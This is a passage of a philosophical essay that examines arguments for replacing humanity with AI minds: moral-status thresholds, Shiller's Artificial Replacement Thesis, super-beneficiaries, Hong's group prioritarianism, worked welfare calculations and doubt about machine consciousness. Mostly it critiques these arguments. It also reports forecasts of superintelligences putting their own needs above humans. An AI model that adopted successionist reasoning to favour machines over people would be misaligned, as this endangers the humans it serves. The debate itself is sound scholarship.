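It is also difficult to set the threshold so that all humans fall above it and all animals below. McMahan discusses conscious humans whose mental capacities, and potential to develop them, are no higher than those of the most developed animals. He thinks most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, yet nobody proposes doing this to a human with the same capacities. Any threshold low enough to protect these humans would also protect the chimpanzee. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan uses "the separation problem" for the challenge of finding a morally significant intrinsic difference between all humans and all animals, and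 he knows of no satisfactory solution.

The better choice is to lower the threshold. People would then have to give up most of their meat and probably a good deal of medical research, but a higher threshold would expose some of the most vulnerable humans to the same treatment that everyone else hopes not to receive from machines. The reply to Nozick's visitors therefore still works, but humans can use it to protect all humans only if they also protect many animals.

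### Why a threshold and not a scale

Someone who wants a threshold must also explain why extra capacity stops mattering once a being has passed it. Nozick asked why an IQ above a certain level should be a reason for others to limit how they treat someone, and whether beings with higher IQs would then be free of such limits towards us. He wanted a trait with an obvious connection to the limits, and suggested the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of it. *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn, 2017) connects this with Nozick's later writing on the meaning of life. People give their lives meaning by freely connecting them to valuable things beyond themselves, and they need rights to have room to do this. On Nozick's view, humans who existed only as food for aliens would lead meaningless lives, even if they served that purpose well.

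This gives a reason for a threshold, because a human who has a life to lead still has one when someone with grander plans arrives. But Milburn suggests that the trait may not exclude all animals, since a cow's affection for her calf might give her life some meaning too.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan offers another reason, based on the Kantian view he prefers, that persons are beings who can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. All persons have the same status, however well or badly they do this. The view is attractive because accountability is mutual. If I can ask you to justify what you are doing to me, and can understand your answer, being better at arguing doesn't entitle you to stop giving me reasons. A brilliant lawyer still owes reasons to a slow client, and a superintelligent machine would likewise owe them to us.

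### Could a successor set a threshold above us?

Buchanan doubts that there is another threshold above humans, even if there is one just below them. If technology greatly improved someone's practical reasoning, he writes, the result would presumably be "an enhanced person" and not a new kind of being with higher status. People already differ widely in their ability to reason, and nobody thinks the best reasoners have higher status than the others.

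Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that this equality is compatible with two kinds of threshold, which he takes from Thomas Douglas. No improvement beyond a *strong* threshold ever makes a difference to status. Moderate improvements beyond a *weak* threshold make no difference, but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ a lot in their Spanish and still belong in the same class, but a student who improves enough moves up. All humans could be in the intermediate class, with nobody yet in the advanced one.

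McMahan describes the advanced class as "supra-persons", who exceed us in psychological capacity by more than we exceed the highest animals. (Agar calls such beings "post-persons".) He observes that most people don't regard anyone as absolutely inviolable. Suppose everyone agrees that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if this is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan then finds it not implausible that saving only 950 or 900 supra-persons could justify killing an ordinary person, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

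These numbers barely support the successionist's case, because getting slightly better terms in a terrible emergency doesn't give a being a right to anyone's home. McMahan also stipulates that supra-persons live longer and are capable of much greater well-being, which could explain the numbers without any difference in status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) discusses a view of this kind that David DeGrazia tentatively defends. On this view, all sentient beings have the same status, but some have more or stronger interests. We should usually save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose, not because humans have higher status. If this is right, the four-step argument fails at its first premise, and the successionist has to argue from how well the machines' lives would go.

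McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements to abilities we already have. But self-consciousness and the capacity to act for reasons emerged when evolution improved simpler capacities in our ancestors, so further improvement might produce other new ones. He suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that people have wrongly believed they have themselves. Or they might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which might be better for moral agency than empathy is.

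Neither suggestion establishes a higher status. A being that felt everyone's pain might well behave better than we do, but so do saints, and nobody may sacrifice a sinner for a saint's benefit. It is unclear why the new capacity should change what others may do to those who lack it, rather than only what its owners can be expected to do for them. McMahan himself says his speculations prove nothing.

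His more troubling point is that a morality with a single threshold, with all of us just above it and all animals below, seems to him "too congenial to be true", like something a self-interested species would invent. The same suspicion applies to a second threshold with the machines just above it, which would be equally congenial to the machines and to people who hope to become like them. Each side therefore needs a reason for its threshold that doesn't depend on its own interests. Buchanan's reason is accountability. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues against him that advocates of the respect-based view are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

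### Agar's argument for a higher status

Agar thinks we shouldn't expect to be able to describe the higher status. If it is based on a cognitive capacity, only someone who had that capacity could fully understand it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the key steps of the proof. Similarly, someone who really understood a post-person's practical reasoning could do some of it, and so would already be a post-person. Agar therefore proposes that we defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

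He uses induction to predict what such beings would conclude. We already recognise three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals have some and persons have more. Because practical reasoning can improve without limit, it would be surprising if all the levels lay within the small range of minds we know, so there is probably a fourth.

The induction is weak, and Agar calls it only moderately strong. The steps he counts don't seem to form a single progression. A rock has no interests, a sheep has them because it can suffer, and a person can also demand reasons. We can understand each difference by itself, but neither gives us grounds to expect another one above persons. Deference is also riskier here than in mathematics. Mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999… equals 1, and anyone with patience can check the proof. The post-persons would be judging their own case, by reasoning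 we couldn't follow, and Nozick's remark about senility applies to them too.

Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserve, but he still fears the result. Besides "supreme emergencies", where someone must die to prevent a catastrophe, he considers "supreme opportunities", where sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. Among humans, such opportunities don't justify sacrifice. For example, we don't perform lethal experiments on unwilling people even if they might lead to a cure. This could be because persons have the capacity for practical reason, which they would keep even if post-persons existed, or because they have the highest moral status of anyone involved, which they would then lose.

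Agar prefers the second explanation because it matches the gaps in status we already know. We feed carrots to rabbits and find it acceptable to perform painful, lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases. Post-persons could likewise find ordinary humans ideal for research into post-person illnesses. But his evidence consists of what humans allow themselves to do to animals. Anyone who thinks the monkey experiments are wrong has no reason to accept the inference, and anyone who defends them by appealing to a threshold already has a different explanation. Post-persons would also have the same reason as we do to prefer the first explanation, because if immunity belongs only to the highest beings around, they too would lose it when something better appeared.

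Suppose, though, that Agar is right about all of this. He concludes that nobody should create post-persons, because they would be exceptionally needy beings whose needs would take precedence over ours. As he puts it, "We avoid creating their needs by avoiding creating them." A superior mind that doesn't exist has no status and no claims, so the successionist needs a separate reason for bringing it into existence. The drawback of Agar's position is that, once post-persons existed, humans could complain only about whoever had made them, not about the post-persons themselves.

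In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that higher statuses are possible but disputes that creating post-persons would be wrong, because the harms could be compensated or outweighed. Agar had anticipated part of this reply. He expects benefits to go to post-persons first, just as doctors would give an expensive Parkinson's treatment to every human patient before any monkey, even though monkeys had suffered to produce it. He also reports a suggestion from Douglas that small differences in status might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar himself expects large differences, since weak thresholds group together wide ranges of ability.

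In a later paper, *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) argues that Buchanan's response fails but that higher-status beings need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity to harm. That may be true, because the newcomers would be very well protected. But someone who takes the losers' standpoint will ask why others' greater safety should console them.

### Martians, vampires and colonists

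H. G. Wells used a role reversal in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which England is invaded by Martians whose minds surpass ours as far as ours surpass those of animals. The narrator asks readers not to judge the invaders too harshly, because European settlers had waged a war of extermination against the people of Tasmania. (He believes that none survived, but Aboriginal Tasmanians live there today.) If it was acceptable for the settlers to take Tasmania because they were better armed, it is hard to see how the English could object to the Martian invasion. Readers who side with the English against the Martians should therefore condemn what the settlers did.

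The comparison between the Martian invasion of England and the settlers' invasion of Tasmania works best against the view that might makes right. A defender of the four-step argument can reply that the Martians are more intelligent than humans, while the settlers were not more intelligent than the Tasmanians. On his premises, the invasion of Tasmania was a crime, but the invasion of England might not be. He can keep the argument if he is willing to say this to the people the Martians are invading.

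History still gives reason for caution about who decides that one party is superior. Williams notes that when racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they appealed to the supposed intellectual and moral weakness of the people they excluded. These claims were false and helped sustain the system. An argument from superior intelligence is open to the same abuse, whether or not some future claim of superiority turns out to be true.

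McGinn, in *Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots* (1993), finds the same reversal in popular films. Invading aliens enslave us or live in our bodies, vampires treat us as a herd, and in the *Terminator* films our own machines hunt us. Audiences cheer for the humans and don't accept that might is right. McGinn thinks these stories express a fact we otherwise suppress, that our dominance over other species is biological luck. He suggests that only distance keeps aliens from making us their playthings. He concludes that we should ask what principles we would want the stronger species to follow if we were the weaker one, and apply them to our treatment of apes.

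McGinn's appeal to luck is not enough on its own, because a difference can be accidental and still matter morally. It is also luck that a stone isn't conscious, and we owe the stone nothing on that account. A meat-eater who believes in a moral threshold that protects persons from being eaten can also consistently side against the vampires, because vampires eat persons. The stories do make the role reversal vivid, since people who calmly agree in a seminar that higher beings might be entitled to sacrifice them don't usually feel that way in the cinema.

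### Whether our treatment of animals counts against us

Humans kill billions of animals a year, mostly for food. People often mention this when they discuss superintelligent AI. They may mean that it would justify machines in treating us the same way, or that it is evidence that machines will.

McGinn illustrates the first claim with an idea for a screenplay. Millions of years from now, apes have become civilised and humans have declined. Unscrupulous gorillas sell humans for experiments, slaughter and prostitution, and want to make the trade legal. They can easily make the case in their propaganda that humans deserve this, because every ape knows from the history books how humans once treated apes.

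Mistreating the weak does not cancel a being's own claims. The humans in the story were born millions of years after the offence, and many people alive today have never defended the way we treat animals. Even the guilty keep some claims. A thief can still object to being murdered, and hurting him does nothing for the people he robbed. If mistreating the weak did cancel a being's claims, machines that mistreated us would lose theirs too, and their successors could do as they liked with them.

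Our conduct can weaken our arguments. Someone who eats pigs because they are less intelligent can't then object to the machines on the ground that intelligence is irrelevant, but he would still have a claim not to be eaten. McGinn hopes only that, if humans had freed the apes voluntarily, they could cite their own example and ask the apes to follow it.

Predicting how a superintelligence would treat us is different from justifying that treatment. A violent father may make his son more likely to be violent, but the son's violence is still wrong. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) tries to forecast how a sentient superintelligence would judge us. He compares its arrival to that of aliens who reach Earth in 2040 after intercepting all our broadcasts. He proposes eight principles it might follow and gives a confidence level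 for each, though he calls the levels subjective and says there is no empirical evidence for the principles.

One of them, which he calls "recurprocity" and holds with high confidence, is that a superintelligence may treat humans as it hopes its own more capable successor will treat it, which resembles Seneca's maxim. He is equally confident that it will put its own needs above those of less sentient species, as humans do. He has low confidence that greater sentience brings better morals or that a superintelligence will favour us for having created it. He also expects a community of such minds to vary more than humans do, with the worst more malicious than we can imagine and the best better.

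A superintelligence that puts its own needs first may give little weight to recurprocity, so the forecast is less reassuring than the principle alone suggests. Recurprocity also requires a superintelligence to have a reason to set a good example for its successor. One that expects to control its successor, or to have none, gains nothing by doing so. Even one that worries about its successor might see little reason to think that kindness to humans would affect what the successor does. Humans could likewise treat other animals well in the hope that their own successors will treat them well, but so far this hope has done very little to improve how humans treat pigs.

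## Better lives as a reason for replacement

A successionist can argue for replacement without claiming that artificial minds have higher moral status than humans. Suppose artificial minds would matter as much as humans do, but would live much better lives on the same land and energy. A planet full of them would then contain more of the wellbeing that parents already want for their children. This argument depends only on welfare, so it doesn't require the machines to be more intelligent than humans.

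### Shiller's argument

Shiller gives the most careful version, which starts from two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, joy, friendship and whatever free will humans have. He concedes that the claim about consciousness is the controversial one. He argues briefly that if signals between neurons control what we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, the copies will act as we do, and we will be under considerable pressure to think they also feel as we do. The second assumption is that designers will find it comparatively easy to leave out human faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly.

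He also proposes the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make future generations much better off whenever we would lose comparatively little by doing so, even if this changes which beings will exist. He supports it by comparison with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which most people already accept. That principle forbids us to improve our own well-being when future generations would lose far more than we gain. A company that warms the climate for profit can't excuse itself by saying that different people would have been born under a different policy.

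Shiller thinks it is hard to accept the ban on harm while rejecting the duty to benefit. When our choice determines who will exist, no particular future person has a level of well-being that we could lower. We can only choose which group will exist, and each would have its own level of well-being, so a duty not to choose the lower level amounts to a duty to choose the higher one. He also observes that most large policies probably have both good and bad effects on the far future. If only the bad effects counted, we would hardly be allowed to do anything.

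His conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design creatures that have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer human extinction and give them the resources. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity could die out within a generation if everyone stopped having children, or it could shrink gradually. The last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He calls replacement the good and decent thing for our species to do but doesn't say it is obligatory, and he allows that people may have a right to keep having children.

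That last allowance weakens the thesis more than Shiller admits. If a tenth of all couples keep having children, humanity doesn't die out, and nothing in his paper justifies stopping them. His argument gives each couple a reason to prefer an artificial child, but it doesn't amount to a plan for extinction.

He answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could build in whatever imperfections help, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal mix by chance. Nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they'll value solvency more. The second is that we should improve humans instead. He replies that building a new design is probably easier than repairing an old one, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humanity is valuable for the sake of diversity. He replies that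 artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could stay on in small communities.

The reply about perfected humans implicitly shifts the argument from the quality of lives to their number. If medicine could make human lives as good as artificial ones, replacement would no longer produce better lives, only more of them. Someone can believe that we should make the next generation better off without believing that making it larger would do so.

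### The utility monster and the super-beneficiary

Nozick described the extreme case in 1974, as an objection to utilitarianism. A utility monster gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, so "the theory seems to require that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". One possible reply is that nobody can imagine such a creature. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but he argued that a large enough population has the same effect and is easy to imagine.

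Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that a digital mind could be a real utility monster. They prefer the politer term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this being, which can have the same moral status as a human, from a *super-patient*, whose interests would count for more because its moral status is higher.

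"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might become more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. Software is quick to copy. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year, and fast hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Digital minds might also feel stronger pleasures. Evolution had reason to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no meal or mating improves them nearly as much per second. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. And if welfare consists in getting what one wants, a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist already has very high welfare.

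Many people will take the star-lover as evidence that this theory of welfare is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that theory, though. They consider theories based on pleasure, desire and objective goods such as knowledge and friendship, and at least some of their nine ways work under each theory.

An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates a single being whose interests outweigh ours with a crowd whose combined interests do. The paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first item on its list is fast reproduction. The two cases do feel different, since starving a village for one ecstatic giant seems monstrous, and feeding ten hungry people instead of one seems much less so. A crowd of contented digital minds resembles the ten hungry people, which makes it a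 harder case for humanists than Nozick's utility monster.

Humans could be crowded out even if nobody reasons as a utilitarian and adds up welfare. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income, paid equally to everyone, in a society where digital minds multiply rapidly. The payment would soon fall below what keeps a human alive. A government could prevent this only by favouring humans or by restricting how fast digital minds reproduce, and both measures would look unjust if it applied them to humans.

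"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" recommends a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. The paper suggests that humans might find it at least 90 percent as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would create astronomical wealth. But the offer is generous only if the resources include other stars, since 0.01 percent of the Earth would confine humans to a small area.

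### Faggella's flame

Faggella's case for a successor is less tidy because it combines two arguments. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes his definition of a worthy successor as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" makes moral value follow from capability, which repeats the argument from superior intelligence. At the New York symposium, according to Vox, he gave a better reason. He said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame. If AI could carry it much further, and produce bliss and moral value beyond anything we can dream of, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

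Faggella's torch metaphor is persuasive partly because a torch loses nothing when it goes out, unlike a person who dies. One can also light a second torch from the first and keep both burning, so the metaphor supports making conscious machines but gives no reason to end humanity. Faggella's argument for ending humanity needs the further premise that there are too few resources for both humans and machines, which Shiller's claim about finite resources supplies.

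Faggella also has a fallback argument. He said on Sutner's podcast that humanity will probably fade out soon after machines with general intelligence arrive, that we won't have much control over this, and that we might at least arrange "a nice way of bowing out". A humanist who shared this forecast could agree with the advice, because if humanity must be replaced, it is better that its successors be decent. But that is no reason to hasten the replacement.

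### A worked example

Suppose all available resources would support 8 trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of 80 a year on some common scale, and 1 percent of those resources would support 8 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50. Digital minds get everything under *replacement*, while under *sharing* humans keep their 1 percent and digital minds get the rest.

The total view adds up everyone's welfare. Replacement yields 8 trillion × 80, or 6.40 × 10¹⁴. Sharing yields 99 percent of that plus 8 billion × 50, which comes to 6.34 × 10¹⁴. Replacement's total is a little under 1 percent higher. The table gives the results of three other ways of adding up the same lives.

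| Method | Replacement | Sharing | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 6.40 × 10¹⁴ | 6.34 × 10¹⁴ | Replacement |
| Average welfare | 80 | 79.97 | Replacement |
| Sum of the square roots of each individual's welfare | 7.16 × 10¹³ | 7.09 × 10¹³ | Replacement |
| Sum of the square roots of each group's total | 2.53 × 10⁷ | 2.58 × 10⁷ | Sharing |

In this example, digital minds are 16 times as efficient as humans, since the human 1 percent would support ten times as many of them, each 1.6 times as well off. Most of this advantage comes from their numbers. If their welfare were only 6, the total view would still favour replacing humans whose welfare is 50, because 80 billion × 6 is more than 8 billion × 50. *Eigenism* objects to this kind of utilitarianism, which seems to demand that we trade human civilisation for a sprawling and barely happy AI population. Shiller's thesis,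 unlike the total view, can escape the objection because it applies only when artificial lives are significantly better than ours.

Eight trillion is a large, invented figure. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, guesses that there could be billions of digital minds by 2050, counting any system that displays enough traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not it feels anything. But the verdict in the example depends on the ratio of 16, so it would be the same for a tiny population.

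### Hong's case for keeping humanity

The bottom row of the table applies a theory from the philosopher Frank Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024). Hong assumes that sacrificing all of humanity to a utility monster would be wrong. People who believe in rights can easily explain why. Hong devised his theory to provide an explanation for people who believe that only welfare is valuable and that we should bring about the best consequences, because he would like them on "Team Humanity" too.

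He first shows how hard this is. His principle of *Beneficent Replacement* states that a population gets better whenever ten super-beneficiaries take the place of one happy human and each has 100 times that human's well-being. A world's humans could be replaced this way one at a time. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final world, with no humans left, is the best in the series. Each step is an improvement on both the total and average views. The same is true on *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to the worse off by applying a function such as the square root to each individual's welfare before adding. The function shrinks the advantage of a very happy life but never removes it, and the newcomers also outnumber the humans they replace. Even on a version that gives no weight to welfare above the human maximum, ten lives at that maximum are better than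 one.

Hong's remedy is to apply the function to groups:

*O*(*X*) = *g*(*w*ₛ(*x*ₛ)) + *g*(*w*ₕ(*x*ₕ))

Here *x*ₛ and *x*ₕ are the shares of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and to humans, and *w* converts a group's share into its total well-being. The function *g* is concave, so each further unit of well-being adds less overall good the more the group already has. *O*(*X*) is the overall goodness of the population. In the worked example, sharing gives a higher *O*(*X*) than giving everything to the digital super-beneficiaries, because the first 1 percent of resources makes a large difference to humans as a group, while the last 1 percent adds hardly anything to the super-beneficiaries' total.

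Hong uses two cases without machines to show that groups matter. In the first, two equally well-off and equally qualified people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think that hiring her would do more good. In the second, a new mall would give 1,000 humans one extra unit of well-being a year each, but would destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears who have five units each. The mall adds 1,000 units and removes 500, yet many people would save the bears. These judgements have other explanations, such as justice or the value of biodiversity. Hong's theory has the advantage of explaining both through welfare alone, but a reader who already values biodiversity doesn't need it.

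The human share of the universe depends on the function *g*, which Hong leaves open. If *g* is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent. At 10,000 times, it gives them 0.01 percent, the same as Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. In the invented example, where the ratio is 16, it gives them one seventeenth, or nearly 6 percent. If *g* is the natural logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the other one is. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so on that version no gain could make up for the loss of a group.

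### The result depends on how the groups are drawn

Hong's theory avoids favoring machines over humans only if it puts humans in one group and machines in another. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a group of one, and the total view if humans and machines form a single group, and both of those views favor the machines.

He suggests that a feature marks out a relevant group if it helps explain large differences in well-being. Whether a being is a human or a super-beneficiary certainly helps explain them, but so does a human's nationality, and a digital mind's design may matter as much as its being digital. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

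In the worked example, the choice of group boundaries largely determines who gets the planet. If we keep the square root, add one term to the formula for each group, and suppose that the digital minds belong to 25 equally large groups, replacement now beats giving humans 1 percent, and the best human share drops to about a quarter of 1 percent. If the digital minds are instead one group and humans form 200 equally efficient nations, the best human share rises to 93 percent, although nobody's life has become better or worse between the two cases.

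Hong answers that we shouldn't expect to identify the relevant groups without using our judgements about who ought to get what. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which relies on how similar possible worlds are to ours. Lewis's followers work out which similarities matter from the counterfactuals they already believe. By the same method, people who share Bob's exact level of welfare aren't a relevant group, because nobody thinks they deserve priority.

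The method is respectable, but it makes the theory unlikely to persuade a successionist. He doesn't share the judgement that humans should get a reserved share, so he'll conclude that humans and machines are not separate groups in the relevant sense. Hong excuses some awkward results by saying that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival", but a theory accepted on those grounds can't give an opponent much reason to want humans to survive.

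Hong's formula also rewards creating new groups. Under it, a government could improve the world by slightly oppressing bald people until they became a separate group, since two groups with about 500 units each score higher than one with 1,000. Hong blocks this by holding that populations containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A world of humans alone is then incomparable with one that humans share with machines, so Hong gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries. He also can't say that replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries is worse than never building them. He can say only that it is worse than sharing the world with them, which is enough for his purpose as long as sharing is possible.

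### Making humans the efficient party

The label swap gives humans the better lives. They have cured their diseases and spread to a planet where 8 billion creatures live at a welfare of 50 on 1 percent of the resources. The creatures harm nobody, but they need a lot of space, and their 1 percent would support 80 billion humans at a welfare of 80. The numbers are the same as before, so the total view implies that the humans should replace the creatures.

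A consistent total utilitarian accepts this. Shiller comes close in a footnote, where he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and devote the resources to artificial creatures, which would also end the suffering of wild animals. His argument therefore survives with a concession that he states himself. That concession fits awkwardly with his reply about diversity, where he counts in favour of replacement the possibility that most of the Earth might return to its natural state.

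Many people who cheer for machines replacing humans would probably find it ugly for humans to remove a harmless species because humans would enjoy the land more. Settlers who said they would make better use of other people's land are also poorly regarded. If machines' greater welfare justifies replacing humans, then humans' greater welfare seems to justify replacing the harmless species. Someone who accepts only the first replacement is relying on more than welfare. They may admire intelligence, or simply find machines more exciting than people.

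He has one good answer, which is that humans could agree to step aside, whereas the gentle creatures have agreed to nothing. Consent is a relevant difference because it applies whoever the parties are. But if he relies on it, his argument supports only voluntary sacrifice.

Hong's theory gives an attractive verdict in the mirror case. It reserves nearly 6 percent of the resources for the gentle creatures, more than they already have, just as it would for humans facing machines. The theory is harder to accept when applied to the animals around us. If polar bears are a group, so presumably are beetles and chickens, and on the logarithmic version each of these groups has as large a claim to resources as humanity does. Hong recognises that human claims could be overridden by those of super-beneficiaries if we favour the happiest group, or by those of insects if we favour the least happy. He regards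 his own view as a reasonable middle ground, but he hasn't settled which function it should use or how to divide beings into groups, and its verdicts depend on both.

Shulman and Bostrom use a similar role reversal to test limits on digital reproduction. Suppose humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring a deposit for each child's upkeep. If people could copy themselves, constitutions would have to stop them from winning elections with clones. Since we would accept these rules for ourselves, we may impose them on digital minds with the same abilities. This principle easily passes the label swap because it restricts an ability, whichever kind of being has it. It can protect humans from being overwhelmed by large numbers of digital minds even if the total view is correct about which world would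 be best.

### Losses to existing people and benefits to possible ones

The 8 trillion digital minds don't exist yet. If nobody makes them, nobody is worse off, but people who give up their children or their future would lose something. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict reading, called a strong person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, so replacement isn't an improvement.

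The strict reading has implausible implications, as Hong illustrates with one of Parfit's cases. If the present generation exploits the environment, it gets 110 units of welfare instead of 100, and the people who come later get 50. If it conserves, different people come later and get 100. Exploiting makes nobody worse off, because the present generation gains and the later people would otherwise never have been born. On this strong person-affecting view, exploiting is therefore no worse than conserving. On weaker views it is worse, because the welfare of future people also counts, whoever they turn out to be. But then the welfare of possible machines counts too, and replacement may be better overall.

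This is the other side of Shiller's pairing of harm and benefit, and it is the best part of his case. Somebody will live on the Earth in either future, and he asks only that we prefer the future whose inhabitants live better, as we do when we conserve. He doesn't have to say that unmade machines have a claim to exist.

Still, the present generation gives up 10 of its 110 units under conservation, whereas under replacement it gives up grandchildren and an audience for most of what it has made. Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice is *comparatively* small, which can mean two things. If we compare the sacrifice with the benefit to trillions, every sacrifice is small, and the principle requires whatever the total view requires. If we ask how much a person can reasonably give up, the sacrifice is small for people who don't want children and very large for many others. Shiller needs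 something like the first reading to justify extinction, but he needs the second to avoid demanding too much of people.

The distinction between existing and possible beings protects whoever already exists, so it stops favoring humanity once digital minds exist. Humans not yet born are then merely possible beings, and a digital majority could cite Narveson's slogan to justify not setting aside land for future human children.

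### Killing and not creating

Shiller forbids killing, but the total view implies that killing the last humans would be the better choice if it were quick and painless. In the worked example, the humans produce 4 × 10¹¹ units a year with their 1 percent, and digital minds would produce 6.4 × 10¹² with the same share. Letting the last humans live out their lives therefore loses 6 × 10¹² units a year.

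Shiller's clause about low cost to ourselves protects living people when humans decide about their own future, but it is less clear what it would mean to a machine deciding about ours. A successor that accepted only the goal of a world with better lives would not be bound by that clause. Anyone who wants to limit replacement to not replacing people who die needs a separate principle against killing, such as a right to life, and has to hold it even when killing would produce better lives overall.

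Hong's theory protects humanity as a group and measures the group by its total well-being. If someone painlessly killed every living human and raised happier humans on the same resources, the human term in his formula would go up. He assumes consequentialism only for the sake of argument and says there may well be other reasons not to replace humanity, which are the reasons that would matter to the people alive at the time.

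### Doubt about consciousness

Shiller assumes that the artificial minds are conscious, but he lists the view that we could never know this as one way to resist the argument. We can include this doubt in the calculation as a probability *p* that the digital minds have welfare at all. Giving them the human 1 percent then adds an expected *p* × 6.4 × 10¹² in welfare and removes 4 × 10¹¹. On the total view, replacement is therefore better only if *p* is above one sixteenth, or 0.0625. Even someone who is 93 percent sure that the machines feel nothing should favor replacement on this calculation.

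The threshold chance of consciousness is one divided by the efficiency ratio, so with Hong's ratio of 1,000, any chance above one in a thousand is enough to favor replacement. As with Nozick's utility monster, a successionist can imagine ever more efficient minds, and so overcome any doubt short of certainty that they aren't conscious.

Estimates of *p* are too unstable to settle the matter near the threshold. For *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of 206 possible indicators of consciousness various systems have, and weighed the answers by 13 views of what consciousness is. Starting from a probability of one sixth for every system, they arrived at 0.08 for 2024 language models, 0.49 for chickens and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They warn against concluding that the models had an 8 percent chance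 of being conscious, because the result depends heavily on the starting point. They are more confident in the direction of the evidence, which they estimate was about 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they weren't. Nobody knows how to choose the starting point, and moving it from one sixth to one tenth lowers the result to roughly 0.05, which is on the other side of the total view's threshold.

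Better evidence about behaviour may not resolve disagreement. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which builds on this model, treats each indicator as evidence only if we assume that a particular level of organisation is the critical one for consciousness. Two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about the level. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that it is no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that leading AI systems are conscious. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Both could be right, and if the threshold were as low as one sixteenth, Berg's modest claim would have enormous consequences.

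*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimate was 90 percent that some computer system could in principle have subjective experience. Caviola and Saad say that their sample probably has too many people who take the idea seriously. Even if the estimate is right, a planner would still need to know whether the particular machines that would inherit the Earth are conscious. The cosmologist Martin Rees states this condition in the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. The experts surveyed also reached no consensus on whether digital lives would be good on balance, and some expected mistreatment, or suffering during training. In the worked example, a welfare of minus 80 would make replacement a catastrophe.

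Even conscious machines might be hard to count. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that today's networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their swarm-like nature would make their consciousness the wrong kind for personhood. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred virtual friends. If every hundred of the 8 trillion minds are one subject with one stream of welfare, the efficiency ratio falls from 16 to 0.16, and humans become the super-beneficiaries.

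Using a probability also hides how lopsided the gamble is. If *p* is 0.1, the expected value of replacement is 6.40 × 10¹³ and that of sharing is about 6.38 × 10¹³, so replacement is still better on the total view. But the expected gain is less than half a percent. It comes with a 90 percent chance that nobody is left to enjoy anything, a risk that disappears if humans keep their 1 percent.

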